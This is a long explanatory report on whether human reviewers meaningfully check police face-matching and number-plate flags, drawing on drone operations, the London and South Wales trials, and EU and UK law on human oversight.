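Number plates are bigger than faces and easier to check. A British plate is 52 centimetres wide, and most of its characters are 5 centimetres wide. In the wide view from 60 metres, each character is fewer than three pixels wide, too few to read. When the camera zooms in to a 5-degree field of view, each is about 37 pixels wide. Plates stand upright, so if the camera points 60 degrees below the horizontal, the characters appear only half as tall.

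An accuracy figure for a plate reader can mislead as badly as one for face matching. Suppose the software reads each character correctly 99 per cent of the time. It will then read a whole seven-character plate correctly 0.99⁷, or 93 per cent, of the time. Most misreadings do no harm, because the wrong number is not on the hot list. But if 100,000 cars pass and one misreading in 1,000 produces a listed number, there will be about seven false flags. If ten listed cars also pass, there will be about nine true flags, so more than four flags in ten will be wrong.

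A reviewer has a much better chance of catching a wrong match with license plates than with faces. She needs no special talent to read the plate herself and see that the software took an 8 for a B. She can also check whether the flagged number belongs to a blue van when the picture shows a red hatchback. Both she and the officer about to pull the car over need the picture as well as the software's text to make these checks. Neither check will show that the hot list is out of date.

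### Adding a second reviewer

An obvious remedy is to have two people confirm each match, as the EU's AI Act requires for some biometric systems. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If each misses a share *p* of false matches, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then:

Both miss = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose each reviewer misses 40 per cent.

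- If their misses are independent (*r* = 0), both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent.
- If the correlation is 0.5, both miss 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 28 per cent.
- If they always miss the same ones (*r* = 1), both miss 40 per cent, and the second reviewer might as well go home.

In the middle case, if the first reviewer approves a false match, the second has a 70 per cent chance (0.28 ÷ 0.4) of approving it too.

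The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but there is good reason to expect some correlation even if the reviewers never speak, because some false matches are harder to catch than others. If half are easy and each reviewer misses 10 per cent of them, and half are hard and each misses 70 per cent, then each reviewer misses 40 per cent overall. Both miss 1 per cent of the easy ones and 49 per cent of the hard ones, which averages 25 per cent, compared with 16 per cent if all false matches were equally hard. Mueller's results suggest that people find the same pairs hard. Different groups of volunteers rated the mismatched pairs, and the groups' average ratings had correlations of about 0.9, though two individuals would agree less closely.

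A second reviewer is less likely to catch a wrong match after seeing the first one's answer. Howard and colleagues told some volunteers that the labels came from a computer and others that they came from a person. The person's label changed the share of false matches that people accepted by 8.3 percentage points, and the computer's changed it by 8.7. The effects were practically the same even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than said they distrusted computers' ability.

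If the first reviewer wrongly approves the man in the red shirt and the second reviewer sees "confirmed", she will accept a weaker resemblance than she otherwise would. If she sees "rejected", she will require a stronger one. Either way her answer moves towards his, so their answers become more correlated. In the example with easy and hard pairs, suppose that seeing "confirmed" raises her misses from 10 to 20 per cent of the easy pairs and from 70 to 80 per cent of the hard ones. The share of false matches that both reviewers miss then rises from 25 to 29 per cent.

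If the second reviewer receives only the flags that her colleague approved, she knows his answer even when the screen doesn't show it. The software could prevent this by sending every flag to both reviewers at once, or by mixing some that he rejected into her queue. The reviewers should also not settle the question by talking. Howard and colleagues describe earlier work by Dowsett and Burton in which pairs who worked together beat individuals, but either did no better than their better member or fell short of what two independent judges would achieve.

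A second reviewer also rejects some right matches. In the festival example, the software raised ten wrong flags and 14 right ones, and a single reviewer approved four of the wrong flags and 12 of the right ones. The table applies the same error rates to two reviewers who must both approve a flag, and whose decisions are as correlated for right flags as for wrong ones.

| Who checks | Wrong stops | Wanted people stopped | Share of stops that are right |
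|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 4 | 12 | 75% |
| Two, independent | 1.6 | 10.3 | 87% |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.5 | 2.8 | 11.1 | 80% |

With no reviewer, the higher threshold led to one wrong stop and ten stops of wanted people. Even two independent reviewers make slightly more wrong stops than that. A second reviewer also adds a salary, while raising the threshold costs no money but misses some wanted people.

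Two people who study the same blurred picture will both miss details it doesn't show, even if they work independently. If the face is nine pixels wide, neither can see a scar that would rule out a match. The second check will usually be more useful if it relies on different evidence. One person could compare the faces while another, who has not heard the result, checks the warrant and other records.

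## Do remote operators hold the decision?

A careful reviewer can prevent a wrong stop only if officers wait for her answer. Police rules usually leave the final decision to an officer at the scene, but everything he knows about the person he is about to stop may come from someone miles away. Drone operations at the US border and in American cities show how much the remote crew can decide in practice. The best evidence on whether officers wait still comes from field studies of face-matching vans in Britain.

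### A search in the Arizona desert

US Customs and Border Protection flies MQ-9 Predator B drones, large aircraft first used in war, from an army base in Arizona. *MQ-9 Predator Drones Hunt Migrants at the Border*, published by palabra, describes a mission a reporter watched there. Two analysts, each with six screens, sat in a converted shipping container, while the pilot and the camera operator worked in another across the base. The team was looking for two adults and a child who had crossed from Mexico and run from a Border Patrol agent.

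The drone's radar marked everything that moved with a coloured dot. Two analysts had already accounted for three agents, three cows and two horses when one of them spotted the migrants. The radar could not identify anyone, so it was the analyst who decided that these dots were the people they wanted. He marked the place and radioed the agents: "We've got an adult male and a child, I think, tucked in this bush."

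Agents were already riding towards the bush on motorcycles. Two people ran out, the camera operator called out their direction, and the agents caught a mother and her child.

The mistake about the adult's sex made no difference that morning, because the agents would have detained any adult they found there with a child. It could have mattered a great deal if they had been looking for a particular man. The analyst voiced doubt, but the agents could not tell whether he was unsure that the adult was male, that the smaller figure was a child, or both.

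The camera operator had even more influence over what happened to the third migrant. He followed the man south and reported that the man had thrown away a backpack. When a helicopter flew over the bush where the man was hiding, the operator told its pilot, "You just passed over him." The agents on board made the arrest, but the operator decided which bush they searched, whatever his formal authority, and without his directions they would probably have missed the man.

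### A plate check while the pilot zooms in

Flock's drones give one operator work that two people used to share. According to Flock Safety's *Flock Aerodome Software Updates* (2025), running number plates from a drone was traditionally "a two-person task", with one officer flying and another checking the plates. Now the software checks a plate against the agency's hot lists as the operator zooms in on it, and notifies her immediately of any match. She can also click once to have the drone follow a vehicle by itself and predict its path when it passes behind trees or buildings.

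Typing a plate into a computer or reading it over the radio could be slow enough to lose a car, which is why Flock advertises its new software as an improvement. But the old method required somebody to look at each character. The software lets the operator skip that step, and she has little reason to check the plate herself when the answer is already on her screen.

In an example from Flock Safety, a drone responding to a burglary alarm reads the plate of a car leaving the scene. The software flags the car as stolen and alerts the officers on their way, who then "know they are dealing with a felony suspect before they even arrive". But they know only that the software has read a number that appears on a list of stolen cars. The owner may already have the car back, or the driver may have borrowed it in good faith. Officers who expect a felon may approach with guns drawn, as San Francisco police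 did in 2009 with Denise Green, whose plate a patrol car's camera had misread.

| | MQ-9 mission | Plate check from a Flock drone |
|---|---|---|
| Who saw the image | The drone's crew and the analysts; the agents worked from radio messages | The operator; officers on their way receive an alert |
| Who knew of any doubt | The analyst, who voiced it without saying what he doubted | The operator, if she reads the plate herself |
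| Who could stop the action | The agents, or anyone in the two containers by radio | The officers, or the operator if she reaches them in time |
| What was logged | A marked spot and a trail on the radar display; palabra mentions no record of the radio messages | The hit, in Flock's system, and the flight, on a public dashboard; Flock Safety mentions no record of whether the operator read the plate |

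A patrol officer can also fly one of these drones from a phone. Flock Safety suggests this for a small department at three in the morning, when one officer may have to answer a burglary alarm alone. Because that officer sees the picture, reads the plate and makes the stop, doubts can't get lost over the radio, but nobody else is there to notice a misread plate.

Flock Safety also uses the phrase "human in the loop", but applies it to flying. *Law Enforcement Drones* (2025) describes a system in which a roadside camera finds a car on a hot list, the drone prepares to fly to the location, and a pilot sends it there with a click. The company presents this as a way to comply with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, which requires some human oversight of the flight. The pilot's click approves the launch, but the pilot may not have looked at the plate.

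### How "I think" becomes a fact

If the analyst's message about the bush had also passed through a dispatcher, the dispatcher might well have shortened it to "adult male and child in the bush". An agent who heard only that would have had no reason to expect a woman. This can happen without anyone lying or being careless, because people on a busy radio channel leave out words that don't tell anyone where to go, especially "I think".

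Several small doubts can also add up to a large one. Suppose the software flags the man in the red shirt at the street festival, and three things have to be true for the patrol to stop the right person:

- The reviewer is 90 per cent sure that the two faces match.
- The camera operator is 90 per cent sure that she is still following the same man.
- There is a 90 per cent chance that the patrol will pick him out from the description "red shirt, by the fountain".

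If these chances are independent, the patrol will stop the wanted man about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). More than one stop in four will be wrong, even though each person was fairly sure of their own part. The officer hears only "wanted man, red shirt, by the fountain".

Agencies can also treat a suspicion as more certain once it has passed between them. Texas National Guard drone crews help the Border Patrol search the Rio Grande valley. In *Texas National Guard drone teams support border partners, strengthen Guard readiness* (Sherman, 2026), one pilot says that "anything that looks suspicious gets passed directly to our partners", who then take action. The crew decides what looks suspicious, and an agent from another organisation decides what to do about it. In the search Sherman describes, a homeowner had reported two people moving through the brush at night. Agents suspected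 them of crossing illegally before anyone in the drone crew had seen them, and the crew never found them.

It would help if operators used a fixed format, saying what the camera shows, what they infer from it, and whether officers should watch or stop the person: "Man in red shirt by the fountain. Possible face match, not confirmed. Watch only." The officer could then repeat the message back, as pilots do with instructions from air traffic control, so that the operator would notice if the officer had missed the word "possible". This takes a few more seconds, which matters when the man is walking away.

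### What officers did in the London trials

In the closest study of how officers handle live alerts, *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) watched six trials of live facial recognition between June 2018 and February 2019. The cameras were on the ground, and the software was older than today's. Reviewers in a control room, usually a van, were supposed to judge each alert before radioing a description to officers on the street.

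The table leaves out alerts that came before the street teams were ready and one repeat alert for a man officers had already stopped.

| Trial | Alerts | Officers tried to stop the person | Stops made | Right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, June 2018 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, July 2018 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
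| Romford, January 2019 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Romford, February 2019 | 15 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| All six | 42 | 26 | 22 | 8 |

An identity check confirmed only eight of the 42 alerts. Reviewers rejected 16 alerts and four people disappeared into the crowd, so nobody checked the identity of those 20. Officers stopped the other 22 people, and 14 were the wrong person. That is a bad result for the human check, because officers had accepted those matches. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that four out of five possible suspects were innocent, which the study doesn't quite support because 20 were never identified. Thompson also reported that the Met attacked the findings.

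The reviewers improved with practice. They accepted the first seven alerts, six of which were wrong, and first rejected one midway through the third trial. On the next day they rejected six of nine. Early briefings may have contributed to the slow start, since an officer said at one briefing that the system was "100% effective" at spotting people on the list.

Police could have prevented most of the wrong stops by raising the match threshold, without any help from the reviewers. Fussey and Murray give a similarity score for each alert in the last four trials, where officers made eight correct stops and nine wrong ones. Raising the threshold from 0.55 to 0.6, the figure POST gives for some British systems today, would have kept six of the correct stops and only one of the wrong ones.

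### Moving before the check was finished

Officers in these trials often set off before the reviewers had decided. Staff in the van sometimes radioed a description while the reviewers were still comparing the faces, to allow more time without losing the person. Each time, officers tried to stop the person, even when the reviewers eventually rejected the match. Fussey and Murray call this a "presumption to intervene", and say that police could make it clearer whether a message means "keep watching" or "stop this person".

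When the reviewers disagreed, the practice in London was to stop the person. *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, by Fussey, Davies and Innes, compares London with trials in South Wales, where disagreements did not always lead to a stop. The London police could therefore have chosen a different practice.

Equipment failures also cut into the time for review. In Soho, a reviewer tried to radio the street team, but neither the radio nor the tablets worked, so he ran after the man himself. Fussey and colleagues record that the person in the watchlist photograph had moles, while the man in Leicester Square had none and his eyes were a different colour. A reviewer can see these differences on a screen, but this one had decided almost instantly.

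At Romford, the police gave street officers phone-sized devices that showed the alerts. These should have solved the problem of officers having only a radio description, and the Met also intended them as a second check. But the devices received each alert at the same time as the van, and they also showed matches below the threshold. On at least five occasions in the second Romford trial, an officer with one of these devices made the decision to stop someone, and two of the five people were correctly identified.

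Street officers never rejected a match that the operators in the van had accepted, but they frequently stopped people whose matches the operators had rejected, so a stop did not require both to approve. In the earlier example of two independent reviewers who each miss 40 per cent of false matches, only 16 per cent got through because both had to approve. If either can send officers, 64 per cent get through (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), compared with 40 per cent for a single reviewer.

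One of the people stopped this way was a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street, where an identity check showed that he was the wrong person. The reviewers in the van probably did their job properly, but they did not control the decision to stop him, because they rejected the match only after the officers had acted on it.

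Waiting also carries risks. In Soho, one officer left the van to catch a man while his colleagues were concluding that the ages in the two photographs didn't fit. The man turned out to be wanted, and was the only correct match of the day. The Star reports a more serious example from Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the Met's work on live facial recognition. She described a convicted paedophile, now back in prison, whom the cameras identified as he walked holding hands with an eight-year-old girl. Few people would want officers to let him out of sight while two reviewers argued. But a drone or an officer can often keep someone in view without touching him, and a force could reserve immediate stops for cases where somebody may be in danger.

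### Later evidence from the field

The South Wales trials show that reviewers can reject alerts in large numbers. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, where many of the watchlist photographs were poor, reviewers accepted 78 of 2,632 alerts. At the other events up to March 2018, they accepted 80 of 268, according to figures from Fussey and colleagues. That is 30 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in London. The Welsh reviewers may have been more sceptical, or their alerts may have been worse. The Welsh figures don't show how many of the accepted matches were right.

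Newer evaluations report far better software but contain less evidence about the officers. ID Tech Wire's *Essex Police reports 57 arrests after live facial recognition evaluation* (2026) summarises a National Physical Laboratory study of 22 deployments. The system raised 173 alerts, none of them false, and officers approached people 143 times. Because there were no false alerts, the study can't show whether officers in Essex would have waited for a reviewer to reject one.

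The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a 'Wild West'* reports that Karen Yeung, a legal scholar who compared police trials including those in London and South Wales, criticises them for not examining how the technology and the people around it affect each other. Handheld face matching is spreading, and Wilding and Dathan found documents in which West Yorkshire Police anticipates giving it to officers in 2026. Daragh Murray, who co-wrote the London study, objects that forces are adopting such devices before the government has finished consulting on new laws. With these devices, the same officer reviews the match and acts on it. This removes the delay, but it also means there is no colleague in the van who might disagree.

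### One person and four drones

Flock's software lets one pilot control up to four drones at once, if the agency has the right FAA waiver. The pilot switches between live windows while the other drones hover or follow automated paths. In a hypothetical example from Flock Safety, a pilot watches a risky traffic stop with one drone and a burglary across town with another, and supplies information to both teams.

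Engineers who study how people supervise robots have a simple way to estimate how many one person can handle, known as "fan-out":

Drones per operator = 1 + (time a drone can be left alone ÷ time it then needs)

Suppose a drone can hover over a scene for 60 seconds before it needs 20 seconds of the pilot's attention. The formula gives 1 + 60 ÷ 20 = 4 drones, but four drones would take up all of her time in each 80-second cycle. If one of them flags a car and the check takes 30 seconds, she must either neglect another drone or rush the check. With three drones she would have 20 spare seconds in each cycle, which is too few. With two she would have 40, enough to check one flag.

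These numbers are invented, and real ones would vary with the weather, the software and events on the ground. The formula is also optimistic because it leaves out the time a pilot needs to recall what was happening in a window she last looked at a minute ago. Even so, a pilot may be able to fly more drones safely when she doesn't also have to check flags, and an agency ought to measure the two limits separately.

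Two alerts close together can overload a police team. At Romford in London, one alert came at 15:27 and another at 15:28. The people in the van were still dealing with the first and had nobody free to radio about the second, so an officer with a handheld device acted on it alone and stopped the wrong person. At a boxing match in Cardiff, two vans raised alerts at nearly the same time, and there weren't enough officers to respond to both.

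Too little work also causes problems. In ten hours, the second Stratford trial produced one alert, which the reviewers wrongly accepted. Fussey and colleagues suggest that an alert comes as a relief after a long dull stretch, which may make reviewers more inclined to accept it, though one alert can't prove this. Reviewers in Cardiff were also bored, but because they had to reject so many bad alerts. People in Wales worried that long shifts of staring at faces in a cramped space would leave reviewers tired and "face blind".

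A longer shift or a third drone has no immediate downside for the agency, so it has a reason to ask for both. It could measure how they affect the operator's review of flagged images by logging how long she keeps each image open and how many other drones she is flying at the time. If she confirms flags after 15 seconds when flying one drone but after three seconds when flying four, the agency will know it is asking too much of her.

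### Who answers for the flight, and who for the identification

American aviation rules assign responsibility for a drone much more clearly than police practice assigns responsibility for what the drone finds. According to the drone company SkyTrade, the pilot is the responsible party under Part 107, the FAA's rules for drones of up to 55 pounds, so investigators know whom to ask first after a crash. An MQ-9, which weighs several tonnes when loaded, flies under other rules.

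The FAA has proposed rules, called Part 108, for drone flights beyond the pilot's line of sight. The rules would cover public safety work among other uses, according to NBAA (2025), the American business aviation association. They would let qualified operators fly without the case-by-case waivers they need now, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. A comparison by the flight-data company AirData shows that the rules would also move responsibility from the individual pilot to the organisation.

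The organisation would still have to name an operations supervisor. Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025) describes this person as responsible for overall safety, compliance and adequate staff training. Operators would also have to keep detailed records and make sure staff are qualified and fit for duty, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025).

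None of this was in force in early December 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the final version had been with the White House office that reviews regulations since 10 July, and that the FAA's legal deadline was 7 December. The final text will probably not differ much from the published proposal. A senior Transportation Department official said in July that the proposal was "very much what's coming", according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*.

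Aviation regulators are therefore moving towards holding the agency accountable, while keeping one named person within it responsible. But these rules cover flight safety, so an operator could follow all of them on a flight that led officers to the wrong car. A waiver to fly four drones at once doesn't mean the pilot has time to read a number plate.

A police force could copy the arrangement for identification without waiting for a regulator. It could name a supervisor who is accountable for the threshold, the age of the watchlist, the training of reviewers and the number of drones each reviewer handles. The Gold Commander in Devon and Cornwall already has much of this role for face matching from the ground. For drones, the supervisor would also need recordings of the radio messages, since the video would not show that an analyst had said "I think" when making an identification.

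## What the law requires of the human check in policing

In the London trials, officers sometimes went after someone before the reviewers had finished comparing the faces. Whether this is legal depends on the country and on what the software flagged. The European Union has detailed rules for faces but very few for number plates. British ministers have promised a statute, but until Parliament passes it, Britain relies on general law and each force's own policy. American rules vary by state. Few of these laws mention drones, but most apply to any camera, including one on a drone.

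### When European police may match faces live

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans police from matching faces live in public places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
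- to find or identify a suspect in a serious crime on the Act's list, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

Police can use these exceptions only if their country has passed a law allowing them, and that law may allow only some of them. The force must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and get permission for each use from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency, officers may start without permission but must ask for it within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results.

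Suppose the man in the red shirt is at a festival in an EU city. A judge could authorise the search if police want him for a stabbing that caused grave injuries, but not if he owes an unpaid fine. Theft isn't on the list of qualifying offences either. By Garbett's account, the arrests that London's cameras have led to are mainly for theft, so an EU force could not have used live matching for most of them. Even for the stabbing, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are specifically looking for, a limit that a commander would struggle to reconcile with a watchlist of 3,000 names.

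Article 5 also bars police from basing a decision solely on the system's output if that decision has an adverse legal effect on someone. This rule is already in force. An arrest clearly has such an effect, but an officer who walks up to the man and asks his name might not have made a decision of that kind.

Article 5 doesn't cover a force that records the festival and searches the video the next day, though a delay of a few minutes would still count as "real-time" under the Act. Article 26 sets weaker rules for later searches. Police looking for a particular suspect must request permission within 48 hours, but they need none to make an initial identification of an unknown suspect if they rely on objective facts directly linked to the crime. Once Article 26 applies, police may not take an adverse decision based solely on a match from a later search either.

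### Two people must confirm a face match, eventually

Face matching that Article 5 does not ban is "high-risk", the Act's label for systems that must meet its strictest duties. Those duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them for this group of systems to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). For systems already on the market before the duties began, the original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to comply.

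The best-known duty is the two-person rule. Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 14*, a deployer may not act or make a decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

"Action" covers more than an arrest. If the control room sends a patrol towards the fountain while the second reviewer is still looking at the pictures, the force has arguably already acted on the identification. The London practice of radioing a description early would then be illegal unless the message only asked officers to keep watching.

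Article 14 does not define "separately". The natural reading is that each person compares the faces and reaches a decision, but the wording doesn't clearly prevent the second reviewer from seeing the first one's answer. Seeing that answer would make the second reviewer more likely to repeat any mistake in it.

The Act's recitals, which explain the law and guide courts but impose no duties, make the rule easier to satisfy. *Recital 73*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people to come from the same organisation or different ones, and one may be the person operating the system. It may be enough for the system to log their confirmations automatically.

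On a drone mission, the camera operator could therefore be one of the two people who confirm the match. But she chose to zoom in on the man, so she would be checking a suspicion she helped to create. The officer on the ground would be more useful as the second person because he can also see the man, provided he had the training and could see both pictures on his phone. He would have to confirm the match from a distance, before he approached.

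The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement or border systems where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The exemption has to come from the law, so a police chief can't make that decision alone. The risk of losing a dangerous man is a good reason to let one person act in an emergency, but it does little to justify exempting searches of recorded video.

An exemption removes the requirement for a second person, but the rest of Article 14 still applies, as does the ban on adverse decisions based solely on the software. At least one person must still make any adverse decision.

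### What the reviewer must have

Article 14 requires the maker to build oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the agency to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, reject that output and stop the system.

They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which few laws mention by name. Awareness may not help much, since the warnings in Barragan's experiment barely reduced how often people accepted the computer's false matches. A maker could meet this duty by adding a page to the training manual, without changing the screen.

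The power to stop the system applies only to the software. A police patrol that has already heard the description will keep looking for the person until someone radios to call off the search.

Under Article 12, the logs of a face-matching system must show when somebody used it, which database it searched, which image produced a match and who verified the result. After a wrong stop, an investigator could use the logs to identify the two reviewers. The Act doesn't require a record of how long each reviewer looked at the faces, though a maker could easily add one.

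The agency also has duties under Article 26. It must follow the maker's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, and monitor how the system performs. It must normally keep the logs for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise. Once these duties apply, a commander who ignored the maker's warning about steep camera angles would be breaking the law.

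Article 27 requires a police force to write an assessment before it first uses the system. The assessment must describe who is likely to be affected, what could harm them, how humans will oversee the system, and what the force will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. Green wants agencies to write a similar report, but the Article 27 assessment need not include trial evidence that the human check works, and nobody has to approve it in public. Police also register these systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see.

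### A face, a number plate and a moving figure

Suppose a police drone raises three flags one evening in 2028, over a city in an EU country that has not exempted its police from the two-person rule. The software matches a man in a red shirt to a suspect, reads the plate of a car listed as stolen, and detects someone moving behind closed food stalls.

The face gets the most protection. A judge must have approved the search, and two people must confirm the match before the force acts.

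The Act sets far fewer safeguards for number plate matches. A number plate is not biometric data, which under the Act comes from a person's body or behaviour, so neither the live-matching ban nor the two-person rule applies. The plate reader is probably not high-risk, unless it also does something else on the Act's high-risk list, such as profiling drivers. One officer can accept a misread plate and send an armed patrol after the car, although a second person would easily catch that kind of error.

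The moving figure gets no special check either, because the software has only detected a person and there is no identification to confirm. That would change if the software compared the person's walk with stored examples, as FarSight does, since a walk can also be biometric data, or if the operator zoomed in and ran a face match. But by then the drone may have followed the person for ten minutes without a second reviewer having to agree. Border agencies' detection software falls under a separate part of the Act.

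### No adverse decision by software alone

An older EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, sets data protection rules for police and applies to all three flags if the data relate to a person police can identify. Article 11 forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises such decisions and provides safeguards. Those safeguards must include at least the right to have a person step in. Decisions based on biometric data need suitable protections of their own.

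A 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice suggests that a police force may not always escape the limits on "solely" automated decisions by having someone click "confirm". The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, which argued that the bank, not the company, decided whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, since a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case.

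The judgment interpreted the EU's general data protection law, whose wording is similar. A lawyer for someone police wrongly arrested could argue that officers drew just as strongly on the software's flag. The argument would be weak against the London trials, where reviewers often rejected alerts, and stronger against a force whose reviewers never rejected any. But reviewers might also reject nothing because the software raised no false alerts, as in Essex.

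### What British courts have decided about the human check

POST notes that Britain has no statute specifically for facial recognition. In the leading case, Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition in Cardiff, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on three points.

The Court of Appeal found, among other problems, that the force's rules left officers too much choice over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, recount that one watchlist category was simply "other persons where intelligence is required". The court did approve of how the system deleted unmatched people's data almost instantly, before any officer could see it, and called this safeguard "crucial".

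The force's assessment of the risks to people's data was also inadequate. It had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect different groups, because it had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

The court did not think the force met its equality duty by having an officer check every match before anyone acted on it. The duty concerns what a public body looks into before it acts, and people make mistakes too, particularly when they identify strangers. A British force therefore can't skip testing its software because officers review the matches. A force that bought face matching for drones would have good reason to test it for bias on pictures taken from above.

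The courts have not told police what threshold to use, so the choice remains with the force. The lower court in Bridges thought it neither necessary nor practical for the rules to specify the software's "sensitivity settings". The Court of Appeal overruled it and found the rules unclear, but its reason was the gaps over whom police could look for and where.

### The challenge to the Metropolitan Police

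Shaun Thompson brought the next major case with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. Live facial recognition in London had mistaken him for his brother, who was on bail, suspected of seriously injuring Thompson. His stop near London Bridge in February 2024 shows how little a human check can achieve even when officers suspect an error. The officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the list, but they still questioned him and made him prove who he was. In Big Brother Watch's *Responding to today's judgment*, he says that his bank cards and passport weren't enough to convince them.

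The court never decided whether that stop was lawful. The Met paid Thompson to settle that part of the claim and replaced its policy in September 2024. The remaining question was whether the new policy gave officers so much discretion that their decisions could be arbitrary. On 21 April 2026 the judges held that it did not and dismissed the claim, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026).

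The new policy allows live matching in three situations: in hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect major events and critical infrastructure, and where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. A crime hotspot is an area about 300 to 500 metres across whose crime rate, or rate of increase in crime, is in the top quarter for the local police area. Between a quarter and a half of all areas of that size could therefore qualify. The judges thought this acceptable because a broad power can still have clear limits.

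The policy gives the human check to specially trained "Engagement Officers", who compare the two images, decide whether the match is "viable", and then decide whether to act. The case did not address how well they do this. The claimants didn't argue that the policy was disproportionate, and they didn't bring a claim under the equality duty, under which the Court of Appeal had discussed the human check in 2020. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) argues that this narrow approach left significant questions unanswered. Thompson said on the day of the judgment that he would appeal.

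Holgate and Farbey would probably have declined to consider drones, as they did permanent cameras and a link to ordinary CCTV, on the principle that courts should wait for a real case. The policy covers only overt use, with signs at the site, so the force would have to tell people on the ground about a drone's camera overhead. The location rules would limit a drone less. A man walking at an ordinary pace crosses 400 metres in under five minutes, so he could soon leave the hotspot. But the policy restricts where police match faces, so a drone that only followed him after the match might not break those rules.

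In England, an officer who makes an arrest must also have reasonable grounds to suspect the person, and the suspicion must be his own. In *O'Hara*, a 1996 case from Northern Ireland, the House of Lords accepted that an officer can rely on what colleagues tell him at a briefing, but not on a bare order to arrest. A message that gives the offence and the reason for the match would probably be enough, but "Stop the man in the red shirt" would not justify an arrest by itself.

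### What Britain changed in 2025, and what it plans

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on automated decisions, including those for police. Previously, police could let software alone make a significant decision only if a law required or authorised it. That restriction still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone, unless the person explicitly consents. For other data, police may let software decide if they tell the person affected, let them object, and let them ask for a human decision. Police can set these safeguards aside for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

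A face flag therefore still needs a person's decision in nearly every case, while a force could in principle let software act alone on a number plate. Under the 2025 Act, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act sets no minimum time for that involvement and doesn't specify what the reviewer must see.

Ministers now want a dedicated law on police facial recognition. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, they promised independent testing for bias, a legal code of practice and a watchdog whose enforcement could lead to a court injunction against a force. Police would be able to use facial recognition only where they believe wanted people could be present. The announcement's only mention of a human decision is a quote from Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism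 policing, who refers to "a real police officer making the final decision".

A statute would need much more detail than that sentence. Parliament could copy the two-person rule, require reviewers to reject a match they can't verify, or limit what officers do after a correct match. The last option would affect many people. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven. Presumably the other 79 were correctly identified and weren't breaking any rule that justified an arrest.

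The new law may also cover more than facial recognition. Digital Policy Alert's *UK government opened consultation on legal framework* records that ministers consulted on rules for "object-recognition technologies" as well, which might include software that tracks an unidentified person from a drone. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government's response to that consultation, refers to "emerging biometric and overt surveillance technologies".

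Twelve campaign groups want a judge or an independent authority to approve each live deployment, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*. That would bring Britain close to Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. The groups also want police to justify their belief that a particular person on the watchlist will be at the location, which would rule out flying a drone over a busy street just to check whether anyone on the list is there.

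The government plans to put the framework in its Police Reform Bill, which had not reached Parliament by mid-November 2026. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, has asked which safeguards will be in the Bill and which in the code, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail* also reports that he wants the law to be updated as face matching spreads to drones and body-worn cameras. Where the safeguards sit matters for reviewers because ministers can usually change a code more easily than an Act. If the duty to check a match is only in the code, a later government could weaken it with less debate.

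### American states

Congress has passed no general law on police facial recognition, and the Constitution contains no rule on how much a computer's match should count towards the grounds for a stop or an arrest. Some states have filled part of the gap.

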